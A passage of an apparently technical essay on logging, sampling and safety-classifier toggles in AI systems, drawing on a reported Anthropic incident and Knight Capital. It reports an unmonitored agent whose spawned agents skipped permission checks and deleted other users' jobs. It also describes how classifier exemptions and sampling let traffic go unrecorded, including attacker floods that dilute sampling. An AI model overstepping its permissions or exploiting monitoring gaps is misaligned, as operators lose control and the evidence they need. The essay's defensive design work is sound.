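    security_log.write(request.id, verdict, blocked, settings)

if blocked:
    return refusal
return model.run(request)
```

To run a test without blocking, an engineer sets `act` to off and leaves the other two on. A dangerous request now reaches the model, but the log records the classifier's flag, the system's decision to let the request through and the settings in force. A reviewer can suspend the account the same day. The program writes the log entry before it runs the model, so a crash halfway through cannot leave an answer unrecorded.

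The travel company's engineer, who suspects that the classifier is slowing down bookings, needs a different setting, `evaluate`. Turning it off for an hour removes the delay if the classifier is the cause, and leaves an entry marked "not evaluated" for every request. If the company has kept the text, it can run the classifier over those requests afterwards. Anthropic had no such markers when it had to scan eleven months of traffic.

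Neither test uses the `record` toggle, and there is a case for deleting it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* argues that logging should stay on however the toggles are set, even during an emergency. The main reason to keep the toggle is that, without it, a fault in the log could stop the whole service. An operator who keeps it for that reason should let only the security team use it, since verdicts are security signals.

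Splitting one toggle into three raises the number of possible states from two to eight, and some of them make no sense. With `evaluate` off and `act` on, for example, an engineer reading the settings could think blocking is active although nothing can trigger it. An operator can avoid this by offering engineers three named modes, such as "enforce", "observe" and "off", all of which keep recording.

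### What Anthropic changed and what critics said

On 31 August 2026, about two weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic announced that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard ones. It had also extended its automated review of transcripts to most other internal uses of frontier agents. Anthropic was responding to incidents in which models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The announcement does not mention the feedback platforms.

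Controls on who gets an exemption address part of the same problem. On the feedback platforms, traffic received weaker protection through a setting intended for somebody else, and a check at the point where a model runs could catch that. But these controls do not determine what the exemption switches off. If one toggle turns off both blocking and logging, an evaluator who has permission to work without blocking could also work without a record.

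Critics worried more about how long the failure lasted than about the original mistake. thezvi objected that such errors often last a long time and operate at enormous scale. thezvi also inferred that when someone claims to have got past a company's classifiers, there is a good chance that they found a route where the classifiers were inactive rather than defeating them. ai.rud.is called the gap "not a minor incident regardless of outcome", because a safety-critical control had failed and the failure had also stopped its logging. That judgement seems right, because Anthropic learned that the outcome was probably harmless only by reconstructing it from transcripts it happened to have.

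Most of the critics also gave the company credit for publishing. thezvi noted that Anthropic did not have to disclose much of this and took the report as a moderately positive sign. The Next Web pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of these reports and had not done so, but also that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports does not show that rivals have no similar gaps. Anthropic thinks its discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for them.

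### An old flag with a new meaning

The internal-use toggle had two effects at once. A toggle can also gain a second effect later, when programmers reuse its name. In the best-known example, which involved ordinary trading software, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 after it reused a flag. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order that also fined the firm $12 million.

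Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which nobody had used since 2003. In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. They intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
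| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it in the router |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August 2012, from about 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention Power Peg before the market opens |
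| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause and remove the new code from the seven correct servers, where Power Peg then starts too |

The flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. That server no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

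A new name for the flag would probably have prevented the loss, because the eighth server would not have recognised it and Power Peg would have stayed inactive. The reused name also misled the people trying to fix the fault. They removed the new code from the other seven servers because it was the most recent change, but that code had kept the flag from starting Power Peg there.

The two cases differ in how quickly anyone could notice them. Knight's error moved prices and built up billions of dollars in unwanted shares, so staff knew within minutes that something was wrong. On Anthropic's platforms, the models answered as usual. An expiry date would have limited the damage at Anthropic by turning the exemption off after a set time, but it would not have helped Knight, which intended the flag to be on. The 97 emails also show that a record is only useful if people read it. Knight had not designed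 those messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally review them.

### Testing for hidden effects

An operator can look for couplings before an incident by testing an invariant, a condition that should hold whatever the settings are: no setting of a diagnostic toggle may change the count of security or audit records. Let *W* be a fixed set of test requests, and let *N*(*W*, *s*) be the number of security and audit records that the system produces when it handles *W* under the settings *s*. For any two settings *s* and *s′* that differ only in diagnostic toggles, the test requires

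*N*(*W*, *s*) = *N*(*W*, *s′*).

To test a toggle, an engineer sends *W* through a copy of the system at the baseline and counts the records, then changes only that toggle and repeats the run. If the counts differ, the toggle controls more than diagnostics.

The test set has to contain requests that the classifier should flag. In the first program above, only flagged requests produce a security record, so a set of harmless requests would give a count of zero with the toggle on or off, and the test would pass. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending such flaggable requests through live filters and treating a filter as compromised if one gets through unnoticed.

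Suppose the set contains 1,000 requests, of which the classifier should flag 20. The two programs would then give these results:

| Program and setting | Security records | Of these, flagged | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toggle, `internal_use` off | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One toggle, `internal_use` on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three toggles, all on | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Three toggles, `act` off | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
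| Three toggles, `evaluate` off | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The single toggle fails the test because its records drop from 20 to 0. But the test misses the change in the last row. With `evaluate` off, the classifier doesn't run, yet the total stays at 1,000 because the system writes 1,000 "not evaluated" records. The test should therefore count each type of record separately, which would show flagged requests dropping from 20 to 0.

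Some differences are legitimate. A model may answer the same request differently on two runs and call different tools, so the test should replay stored model outputs. Changing a toggle should itself create an audit record, which the engineer has to leave out of the comparison. Turning off `act` also lets requests that the system would have blocked reach the model. If five of them lead to a changed booking, there will be five more audit records. `act` is therefore not a diagnostic toggle, and changing it needs the security team's approval even when the purpose is diagnostic.

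Coupling makes labels unreliable, so they cannot be used to choose which toggles to test. A safer rule is to test every toggle that an engineer is allowed to change without asking the security team. This rule would cover an internal-use exemption, which might not look like a telemetry setting to anyone.

### Too many combinations to test

Toggles interact, and nobody can test every combination. Twenty on/off toggles have 1,048,576 possible settings, which would take about two years to test at one minute per run. Large systems have far more than 20 toggles.

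The objection is correct, but much smaller tests find many of the faults. Changing one toggle at a time takes 20 runs after the baseline and would catch a coupling like the one in the first program, where one toggle alone removes the records. Eight well-chosen settings of the 20 toggles can include all four combinations of every pair, which makes faults that need two toggles manageable too. If one of those eight runs fails, the engineer still has to find out which pair is responsible, and the runs may miss a fault that needs three toggles.

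Checking conditions in pairs is worth the effort. In another incident from Anthropic's August report, which ai.rud.is recounts, missing permission checks and missing monitoring, each harmful alone, occurred together. An employee whose AI use was outside both logging and automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused this agent to start others that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. Because it skipped those checks, one of them was able to delete a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

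A better answer to the objection is to write the program so that most combinations of toggles cannot matter. If a separate component stores the verdicts and has no access to the toggle values, no combination of toggles can make it stop storing them. An engineer can confirm this by checking what the component can read, without running a million tests. Giving it access to a toggle later would require a visible code change, which a reviewer can reject.

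A toggle can affect records even when no code connects the two. If debug logging on one server fills a disk that the security log shares, security records are lost. A test with 1,000 requests would probably not fill the disk, so the operator should repeat it at the volume of a busy day. Storing security records separately, or reserving space for them, prevents this problem.

An operator also needs to run the test on every platform, with the settings that are live there, and to check that all servers have the same code. At Knight, seven of the eight servers would have passed. At Anthropic, a test of the ordinary public service could have passed throughout the eleven months, because the toggle was on for the feedback platforms. Testing every platform requires a complete list of them, which Anthropic's February assessment lacked. If a platform is not on the list, the operator can only catch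 the problem by noticing in live traffic that records are missing.

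## Sampling: how cutting volume loses rare events

Sampling removes records on purpose, unlike a coupled toggle, which removes them by accident. A missing record is therefore normal and gives nobody a reason to investigate. How much evidence an operator loses depends mostly on when the sampler decides what to keep and how often the relevant event happens.

### When the sampler decides

Head sampling decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. When r-7f3a reaches the gateway, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below the sampling rate. The gateway sends this decision along with the request, and downstream components apply it. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, OpenTelemetry's software never creates the spans of an unsampled request. This keeps overhead low. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2022) reports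 that the tracing tool Jaeger keeps 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems keep only 0.001%. But the sampler cannot favour requests that fail, because it decides before anyone knows which ones will.

Tail sampling decides once the request has finished, or after a fixed wait:

1. Every server records all its spans and sends them to a collector, a program that gathers telemetry. All spans of one trace have to reach the same collector.
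2. The collector holds them in memory, for 30 seconds by default in OpenTelemetry's version.
3. It checks the trace against a list of policies, such as "keep any trace with an error" or "keep 5% of everything".
4. It forwards the trace to storage or deletes it.

Tail sampling saves storage but not the work of recording and sending traces. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at a 1% rate.

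With either method, a trace is useful only if all its parts are kept. If the gateway, the model server and the agent software each sampled independently, most of the traces kept would be missing parts. Trace-consistent sampling prevents this by making every component reach the same decision about a request. Each component converts the trace's identifier into the same number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if that number is below the sampling rate. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies*, a guide for an open-source search and monitoring tool, recommends combining this with a parent rule, under which a component follows the decision that arrives with a request and makes a new one only if none arrives.

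A gateway should not apply the parent rule to requests from the public internet. Callers could mark their own requests as unsampled, or pick an identifier that the sampler will drop. The gateway should discard the caller's sampling mark and identifier and create its own.

### How a cut in traces spreads to logs

Lowering the sampling rate for traces may also remove logs. According to Microsoft's configuration guide for Application Insights, the company's OpenTelemetry software drops logs belonging to unsampled traces by default, though operators can opt out. Metrics are unaffected, as are logs written outside any request, such as start-up messages.

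The guide's rule depends only on the trace, so an Error message inside an unsampled request is lost, although Microsoft's general advice for .NET is not to sample errors. Suppose an administrator gives account 4471 access to every customer's bookings, and the program logs this during a request. If someone has cut trace sampling to 10%, the log entry has only a 10% chance of being kept, even though nobody changed a log setting. Not all Microsoft products behave this way. The plain .NET logging library links log sampling to trace sampling only if a programmer adds that link.

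Sampling may start without anyone deciding on it. Microsoft's monitoring software for Java now keeps at most about five requests a second unless developers configure it otherwise. Microsoft's *Azure.Monitor.OpenTelemetry.Exporter_1.6.0-beta.2* (2026), the release note for a .NET test version, lists the same change, from keeping every trace to keeping five a second. A routine library upgrade can therefore reduce what a system records without leaving an entry in its toggle history. AWS's *Trace sampling rate* gives another low default, one request a second plus 5% of the rest.

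A limit per second also makes the sampling rate depend on traffic. If the limit is *L* and *R* requests arrive each second, the effective rate is *L*/*R* whenever *R* is larger than *L*. At 50 requests a second, a limit of five keeps 10%. If an attacker adds 450 harmless requests a second, the same limit keeps 1%, so the one request that matters is a tenth as likely to be kept.

### The odds that an event survives

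Let *p* be the sampling rate, and suppose the sampler decides about each event independently. It drops an event with probability 1 − *p* and drops all of *n* events with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an investigator needs a whole sequence of *k* events, the chance that sampling at rate *p* keeps them all is *p*ᵏ. At a rate of 10%, the chance of keeping at least one of five events is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, but the chance of keeping all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

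Trace-consistent sampling keeps or drops all the events in a trace together. If the five events belong to one trace, the chance of keeping the whole sequence rises to 10%, and the chance of keeping at least one event falls from 41% to 10%.

| Chance of keeping | At a rate of 10% | At a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | 10% | 1% |
| At least one of 5 independent events | 41% | 4.9% |
| All 5 independent events | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
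| All 5 events of one trace, sampled consistently | 10% | 1% |
| At least one of 40 independent events | 98.5% | 33% |

Consistency within a trace doesn't help when an attack covers several requests. A thief who logs in, changes the password, looks up a booking, replaces the contact address and asks for a refund has made five requests with five identifiers, so the chance that all five were kept is again 0.001%. The operator could sample by account instead of by trace. That would give complete histories for 10% of accounts, but the other 90% would go unrecorded until somebody changed the rule.

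Sampling can hide even an attacker who needs many attempts, such as the one in the last row of the table who rewords a dangerous request 40 times, because a detector rarely raises an alarm over one borderline score. If it needs five from the same account, a 10% sample will include enough of the 40 attempts only 37% of the time. The security team would have to lower the alarm's threshold along with the sampling rate, and would then get more false alarms.

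### Why sampling works for diagnosis

Sampling is still a reasonable way to study common events. If 10,000 requests fail in a day and the operator keeps 1%, about 100 failures are recorded. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate that is usually within 2,000 of the truth, which is accurate enough to show that something is wrong. If only five requests fail each day, the estimate is zero on 95% of days and at least 100 on the others.

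*Dapper, A Large Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, which describes Google's tracing system, reports that for services with very high traffic "aggressive sampling does not hinder most important analyses". It mentions sampling rates as low as 0.01%. At that rate, a fault has to occur about 30,000 times before the chance of capturing at least one example reaches 95%. But if a service handles 10,000 requests a second and the fault affects 1% of them, that takes only five minutes.

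The same reasoning fails for unusual behaviour. *Gleaner* (2026), which proposes a new sampler, examined the routes that requests take through a benchmark system of many small services. The most common 24.3% of routes accounted for 82.3% of traces. A random sample would therefore consist mostly of near-duplicate traces from these routes, and only about 18% of it would come from the other three-quarters.

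Many systems are also too small to need sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests avoiding it at tens of small traces a second or fewer, and OpenSearch recommends keeping everything when traffic is below 100 requests a second. The travel company's million requests a day average about 12 a second, so it would have a reason to sample only if its traces were unusually large. Some operators cannot keep everything. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at the Chinese company Alibaba produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day, or roughly 20 million gigabytes.

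### The argument for exempting security and audit records

The case for leaving security signals and audit records out of sampling has four premises:

1. A single one of these events can matter by itself.
2. Uniform sampling discards most of them.
3. Nobody can recover an event after the sampler has discarded it.
4. Keeping all of them is cheap.

If all four hold, an operator who samples these records saves a little money and permanently loses evidence that someone may need.

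Single events matter most clearly in audit records, because a customer who denies asking for a change is disputing one booking. The case is weaker for security signals, because attacks often leave many events and a detector may still work on a fraction of them. Before the security team approves a lower sampling rate for such a signal, it should calculate how often the detector would miss an attack, as in the example of the 40 reworded requests.

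Uniform sampling saves much money only at rates that discard most events. Cutting volume by 99% discards 99% of everything, including events needed as evidence. Tail sampling can instead keep a larger share of the traces engineers want for debugging. In *Control trace volume with OpenTelemetry tail-based sampling*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Meyer and Cai used it to reduce 1.87 million traces from an artificial ride-hailing service to about 27,000, two-thirds of which were slow or had failed. But a login with a stolen password succeeds and takes no longer than any other, so their policies would treat it as healthy traffic and keep it at a rate of 1% or 5%, depending on the service.

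Huang and colleagues counted analysts' searches for traces at Alibaba over about a month in early 2024, when the company combined head and tail sampling. On average, 27.17% of searches failed because the sampler had not kept the trace. These were real searches, but the analysts were working on ordinary software, not security investigations, and the researchers were promoting an alternative. The study suggests that sampling rules written in advance are a poor guide to what people will later want to see.

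Whether the loss is permanent depends on the design. In Hindsight, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, each server keeps every trace in its own memory for a while before overwriting it. If a program detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay, the system collects the matching data from all the servers before it disappears. This saves traces of rare faults with little overhead, but Zhang and colleagues expect the data to last only tens of seconds. At Alibaba, analysts discovered on 25 March 2024 that they needed records of particular requests from 21 March. Misuse is probably more often discovered late, as in that case, than detected immediately, as a crash would be.

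OpenTelemetry also suggests sending unsampled data to low-cost storage "just in case". As long as operators keep that data, they can recover events that sampling dropped, but they are still recording everything and have only made most of it slower to search.

### What exemption costs

The fourth premise depends on how many records are exempt. Let *N* be the daily number of records, *e* the exempt share and *p* the sampling rate for the rest. The system then keeps

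*N* × [*e* + *p*(1 − *e*)].

The table applies this to 100 million records a day and a rate of 1%. Its cost calculation assumes one kilobyte per record, 30 days of retention and the price of $0.50 per gigabyte per month that Huang and colleagues use.

| Exempt share | Exempt records a day | Kept from the rest | Total a day | Storage cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $15 |
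| 0.1% | 100,000 | 999,000 | 1,099,000 | $16 |
| 30% | 30,000,000 | 700,000 | 30,700,000 | $460 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 0 | 100,000,000 | $1,500 |

An ordinary website, where logins and permission changes are a tiny part of the traffic, is close to the second row. Exempting these events from sampling raises its volume by about a tenth, from 1 million records to 1.099 million, which is a reasonable increase.

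AI agents can push a system towards the third row, because almost everything an agent does may need an audit record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct what an agent decided and did. It advises developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Tool calls alone make up two of the eight spans in r-7f3a, or 25%. If 30% of records are exempt from sampling, the system keeps 30.7 million records instead of 1 million. Cutting the sampling rate for the rest from 1% to 0.1% removes only 630,000 of those 30.7 million records, about 2%.

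Exemption can therefore be expensive compared with sampling everything, but $460 a month is little for a company with this much traffic. The size of each record affects the cost more than the number of records. If each exempt record contained 50 kilobytes of conversation, storing the 30 million daily records would cost about $22,500 a month. This estimate excludes any fees that commercial monitoring services may charge for receiving data.

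### Objections from cost, privacy and alert noise

Operators can reduce a large bill by making the exempt records smaller. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, would require only standard traces for low-risk operations but more for high-risk ones, including hashes of the complete input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and anyone who later has the text can check that it matches. A different proposal, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), would put a summary of the input in each action record, with a reference to the full version stored elsewhere. The operator can then delete the full version sooner. If the operator keeps the 50-kilobyte conversations for seven days and a one-kilobyte record of each for 30, the monthly cost falls from $22,500 to about $5,700.

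Traces compressed for diagnosis may lack details that an audit needs. Huang and colleagues' Mint splits each trace into a pattern that many requests share and the details that differ. It keeps the pattern for every request but the details only for sampled ones, and on average cut storage to 2.7% of the original. If request r-7f3a were not sampled, Mint would show that it went through `find_booking` and `change_booking`, but not whose booking changed. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) instead removes individual spans from each trace. An operator could adapt this to keep every request's tool-call spans and drop some of the others.

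Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete record of what an agent did for people also contains information about them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, private documents and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. It calls for limits on what the logs are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, and for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

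Sampling does not protect privacy well, because it protects most people only by chance and fully exposes everyone in the sample. Dropping the conversation text from every record protects everyone, and the record can still show that the assistant changed booking 88213 for its owner. If the record stores hashes, short values such as booking numbers need a hash that also depends on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone can try every possible booking number until the hash matches.

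Storing 30 million records a day need not overwhelm security staff with alerts, because a record can be stored without triggering one. Particular Software, which makes tools for message-based systems, writes an audit trail in which allowed actions have the level Information and denied ones the level Warning. Staff can set alerts on denials alone and keep the allowed actions in storage until someone asks about them. A separate pipeline for the exempt records makes this easier, since alert rules written for engineers don't apply to them.

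*Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, published by MLflow, an open-source project for AI developers, goes further and advises skipping sampling entirely for calls to language models and agents. This is simple, and it is probably right at low volume. In a large system, it also keeps every timing measurement and debug detail, which the argument for exempting these calls does not justify.

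### Recording everything and reviewing a sample

A low review rate is no reason to record less traffic. AI companies review some traffic at low rates because reading all of it takes too much time, and people sometimes defend a low recording rate by saying that nobody would read the rest anyway.

Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and the operator reviews 1% of conversations. The chance that the initial review includes a given harmful conversation is 1% whether the operator records everything and reviews a 1% sample, or records only that sample and reviews all of it. But if someone reports the account three weeks later, an operator who recorded everything can open the conversation, while one who recorded only the sample has a 1% chance of having it.

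A full record also lets reviewers choose what to read. They can start with the conversations that a classifier scored highest, or return to old ones when they learn of a new kind of attack. Anthropic's later scan of its contractors' transcripts depended on such a record. If the company had kept only a random 1%, the scan would have covered about 1.3 million exchanges instead of 133 million, and finding nothing would have been much weaker evidence that there was nothing to find.

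The operator can keep all conversations for 30 days under tight access rules, review some of them, and keep only those that raise a concern for longer. The rest can't be recovered if misuse comes to light after 30 days, so the retention period should be based on how long it usually takes to discover misuse.

### A policy that decides exempt records first

A safe policy looks at the class of a record before it considers any sampling rate. In the following pseudocode, `fraction` converts a trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1:

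```
# Runs before any sampler
if record.kind in ["security", "audit"]:
    evidence_store.write(record)           # all of them
elif record.kind == "diagnostic":
    if fraction(record.trace_id) < 0.01:   # same result on every server
        diagnostic_store.write(record)
else:                                      # missing or unknown label
    evidence_store.write(record)
    unlabelled_count += 1
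```

An engineer who needs to save money can lower 0.01 without affecting the first branch. The last branch keeps records that a programmer forgot to label. Keeping them uses some storage, and their count shows when someone needs to add the labels.

Many systems approximate this with a force-keep rule, which makes the sampler keep any trace that contains an important event. autotel's *Audit Logging* describes a library that, by default, marks the trace of every audited action to be kept. Developers can also mark a single request by hand while they debug it. In OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), one example policy keeps all traces with the attribute `app.force_sample`.

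Force-keeping preserves whole traces, so it stores a lot of diagnostic data when audited actions are common. The earlier estimate was 48 kilobytes of diagnostic signals and 4 kilobytes of audit records per request. If half of the travel company's million daily requests change a booking, the rule keeps 24 gigabytes of diagnostic signals a day to save 2 gigabytes of audit records. autotel lets programmers turn the mark off for high-volume audit events that have separate retention, which is better for agents.

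Some platforms don't provide a separate route for audit records. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* says its agent platform writes login events, permission decisions and the outcomes of tool calls to the standard log output, and leaves storage to whatever system the operator connects. If that system samples ordinary logs, it samples these too unless the operator adds an exemption. In a .NET program, following Microsoft's advice to sample Information messages would drop some records from an audit trail like Particular Software's, which logs every allowed action at that level. A rule that keeps 100% of the audit category prevents this, because the .NET sampler applies the rule that most closely matches the category. But .NET uses only one sampler at a time, so registering a second one later replaces the first and removes the exemption.

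### How full buffers and rate limits defeat the policy

A rule that keeps all important events can apply only to events that reach it. For systems with more than 1,000 requests a second, OpenSearch recommends head sampling at 5%, followed by a tail sampler that keeps every error. As the guide notes, the tail sampler receives only 5% of traces, so 95% of failed requests still have no trace. A force-keep mark also cannot save a span that head sampling prevented from being created.

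Policies can also override one another. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation for the component, every policy produces a decision by default, and a single "drop" outweighs any number of "keep" decisions. Under this rule, putting the exemption at the top of the list would not be enough, although OpenSearch's guide states that the first matching policy determines the outcome. Meyer and Cai had a rule to keep all traffic from their test environment, but a rule that dropped routine health checks overrode it. An engineer who adds a drop rule for a noisy part of the booking service during an incident could likewise delete traces that the exemption was supposed to protect. Each drop rule therefore has to exclude the exempt classes.

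Even correct sampling rules fail when the collector runs out of room. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler holds 50,000 traces in memory by default. With a wait of 30 seconds, that is enough for about 1,667 new traces a second. Above that rate, according to the monitoring company SigNoz, the sampler deletes the oldest traces before checking them against any policy and increments a counter of traces dropped too early. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service. Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* documents a setting that makes the sampler wait for space instead, but it is off by default, and turning it on makes the waiting data pile up elsewhere.

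Agents make the buffer problem worse because they work for longer. A sampler that decides after 30 seconds cannot take into account a harmful tool call in the eighth minute of a ten-minute task. Extending the wait to ten minutes would cut the buffer's capacity to about 83 new traces a second. The sampler also has an optional size limit and immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. The longest agent runs, which contain the most actions, would be the most likely to exceed that limit.

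Rate limits have a similar effect. A composite policy in OpenTelemetry divides a fixed number of spans per second among its rules. If errors may use half of 5,000 spans, a burst of 10,000 error spans exceeds their share, and a rule meant to keep all errors keeps them only until the allowance runs out. Application Insights has a daily cap on the data it accepts. Microsoft recommends it only as a last resort, because reaching the cap stops collection until the next day. Debug logging left on by mistake could reach the cap by noon, and that afternoon's login records would not be collected.

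Even a program that does no sampling may lose records when it exports them. AI.Sentinel's *OpenTelemetry forwarder* describes a component that sends audit records about AI systems to a collector through a queue that holds 2,048 records. If the collector goes down while the system produces 100 records a second, the queue fills in about 20 seconds, after which the software drops new records. AI.Sentinel's own counter of dropped records stays at zero, because the loss happens in a layer below it.

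Besides separate storage, exempt records therefore need their own queue, buffer and data allowance that diagnostic traffic cannot use up.

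## Requesting and justifying a change

Even when separate queues and storage protect evidence from a badly chosen sampling rate, an engineer still has to request each change, give reasons and get an answer from someone who understands its effects. Writing the request down makes the engineer work out details that are easy to skip while a system is failing, such as whose data the change will capture.

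### A complete request

Suppose that over three days, 14 `change_booking` calls by the travel company's booking assistant failed for one customer, account 5820, while the same call worked for other customers. The spans of the failed calls show the tool's name, the duration and the error category `invalid_argument`. The company's audit records add the booking and the outcome. Neither includes all the arguments the model sent, so engineers can't tell what the booking system rejected.

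A request to turn on `record_arguments` could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which argument of `change_booking` does the booking system reject for account 5820? |
| Why existing telemetry cannot answer it | Spans give only an error category. Audit records identify the booking, but not the requested date or fare. The same change works on the test system |
| Exact setting | `record_arguments` from off to on, for failed `change_booking` calls only |
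| Scope | Account 5820, on all production servers; about five failed calls a day |
| Class of records affected | Adds diagnostic signals; leaves security signals and audit records unchanged |
| Data newly captured | Booking number, requested date and fare type, in a store with three readers and seven days' retention. The software removes names and passport numbers first |
| Owner | J. Lindqvist, booking-assistant team |
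| Expiry | 24 hours after approval |
| Rollback step | Set `record_arguments` to off for account 5820, then check that the next failed call has no arguments on its span |
| Approver | T. Moreau, same team |

The work is finished when the question is answered. Once Lindqvist can name the rejected argument, the toggle can go back to off, even if 20 hours remain. A request to "investigate booking errors" has no such end point. The owner is one person because members of a team can each assume that someone else will end the change.

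The 24 hours also follow from the question. If failures arrive independently at a steady rate of 14 in three days, one day has a 99% chance of including at least one. An hour would have only an 18% chance, and Lindqvist would probably have to ask again.

An engineer also has to check that the new setting records the data needed to answer the question. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a setting that records what its tools return. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, this setting records nothing for a call that raises an error, because the software writes the record when a call returns successfully. Someone investigating failed calls could therefore turn it on, collect file contents and command output from calls that worked, and learn nothing about the failures. A different setting, for tool details, adds the full error message.

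### Weighing the need against the harm

The need for a change depends on how much harm would result from leaving unanswered the question it is meant to answer. The customer with account 5820 has to phone the company to change a flight, which is annoying but tolerable for a day, so the fault justifies capturing only a little data. A fault that changed the wrong flights for many customers would justify capturing more.

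The harm depends on how many people's data the company stores, how sensitive it is, who can read it and for how long. Several settings might capture enough to answer the question about account 5820, but some capture far more data than others. The table assumes that half of the company's million daily requests change a booking and that this customer sends 12 of them, five of which fail.

| Setting, for 24 hours | Calls whose arguments the company stores | Chance of capturing at least one of the five failures |
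|---|---|---|
| All `change_booking` calls | 500,000 | 100% |
| A random 10% of those calls | About 50,000 | 41% |
| All such calls for account 5820 | 12 | 100% |
| Failed calls for account 5820 | 5 | 100% |

The random sample is the worst choice because it would probably miss the fault while capturing data about tens of thousands of unrelated bookings. *How To Turn On Debug Logging For One User In Production* (Dwyer, 2026) cites a GitLab engineer who complained that, with a sampling rate of 0.1%, there is no trace data for a particular user who reports a problem. Dwyer's company sells targeted-logging software, but the arithmetic supports the complaint.

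Readers and retention matter as much as the number of calls. Multiplying records by readers by days of storage gives a rough way to compare settings. If 200 people can read the general log store and it keeps data for 30 days, recording all 500,000 calls gives 500,000 × 200 × 30, or 3 billion. The request above, with 5 records, 3 readers and 7 days of storage, gives 105. The measure doesn't account for a passport number being more sensitive than a flight date, so it is useful only for comparing settings that capture the same fields.

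The question required in advance can describe a symptom, such as why response times for one customer doubled on Tuesday, because engineers often know only that something is wrong. If the narrow setting finds nothing, a second request can widen it. Dwyer also describes a technique that doesn't require engineers to choose in advance what to log. The program holds debug messages in a small memory buffer, continually discards old ones, and writes the buffer to the log only when an error occurs, so engineers get the messages that led up to a crash. The technique doesn't help if the assistant moves the wrong flight without raising an error.

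Detailed logging can also interfere with the investigation by slowing the program and changing its timing, which may make the fault disappear. If the complaint is about slowness, the request should estimate the extra load from logging so that engineers can tell how much of the measured delay it causes.

Engineers usually ask to record less in order to save money, and the harm is lost evidence. The engineer should estimate the saving. In the earlier estimate, keeping 30 million exempt records a day cost about $460 a month, and saving that much is a poor reason to lose the login history.

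### Passwords in internal logs

Debug data is risky partly because of where it goes. Dwyer notes that a log store often has more readers than the database and a different retention period, and that an outside company may run it. Turning on debug messages for one user can therefore unintentionally move that person's data to a less secure place.

In the spring of 2018, two companies discovered that passwords had reached their logs. On 1 May, GitHub, which hosts software projects, emailed some users to say that a recently introduced bug had recorded their passwords in plain text when they requested a password reset. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Exposed Passwords of Some Users* reports that the company described the number affected as small and required those users to choose a new password to regain access. Arsene (2018), in *Unspecified GitHub Bug Internally Exposes Passwords in Plaintext*, notes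 that GitHub found the problem in a regular internal audit and gave no details of the bug.

Two days later, Twitter made a similar announcement. It asked its more than 300 million users to change their passwords (Krebs on Security, 2018). *Do you have a Twitter account?* (Dissent, 2018) reproduces the statement, in which Twitter blamed a bug that stored passwords "unmasked in an internal log" and reported no sign of a breach or misuse.

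Both companies normally stored only a hash of each password. But a login program has to receive the password itself to compute the hash, and Twitter's software wrote the password to the log before hashing was complete, according to Windows Central's *Twitter asks users to change passwords after bug exposed them*. Storing only a hash in the database could not protect a password that the program had already written to a log.

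Neither company blamed a debug toggle, so the cases show how debugging can expose passwords but not how often it does. A debug message also copies data out of a running program, often before the program has protected it. In an AI system, a customer may also paste a password into a prompt, or a developer may write a tool that takes an access key as an argument. Software can remove a field that always holds a passport number, as in the request for account 5820, but it cannot reliably recognise a password in free text, so recording a few named arguments is safer than recording a whole conversation. A leaked password is also easier to deal with than a leaked conversation, because its owner can replace it.

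### What AI software captures by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content out unless someone opts in. According to OpenTelemetry, recording content directly on spans is suitable mainly where the volume is manageable and the storage meets applicable privacy rules, for example in test environments.

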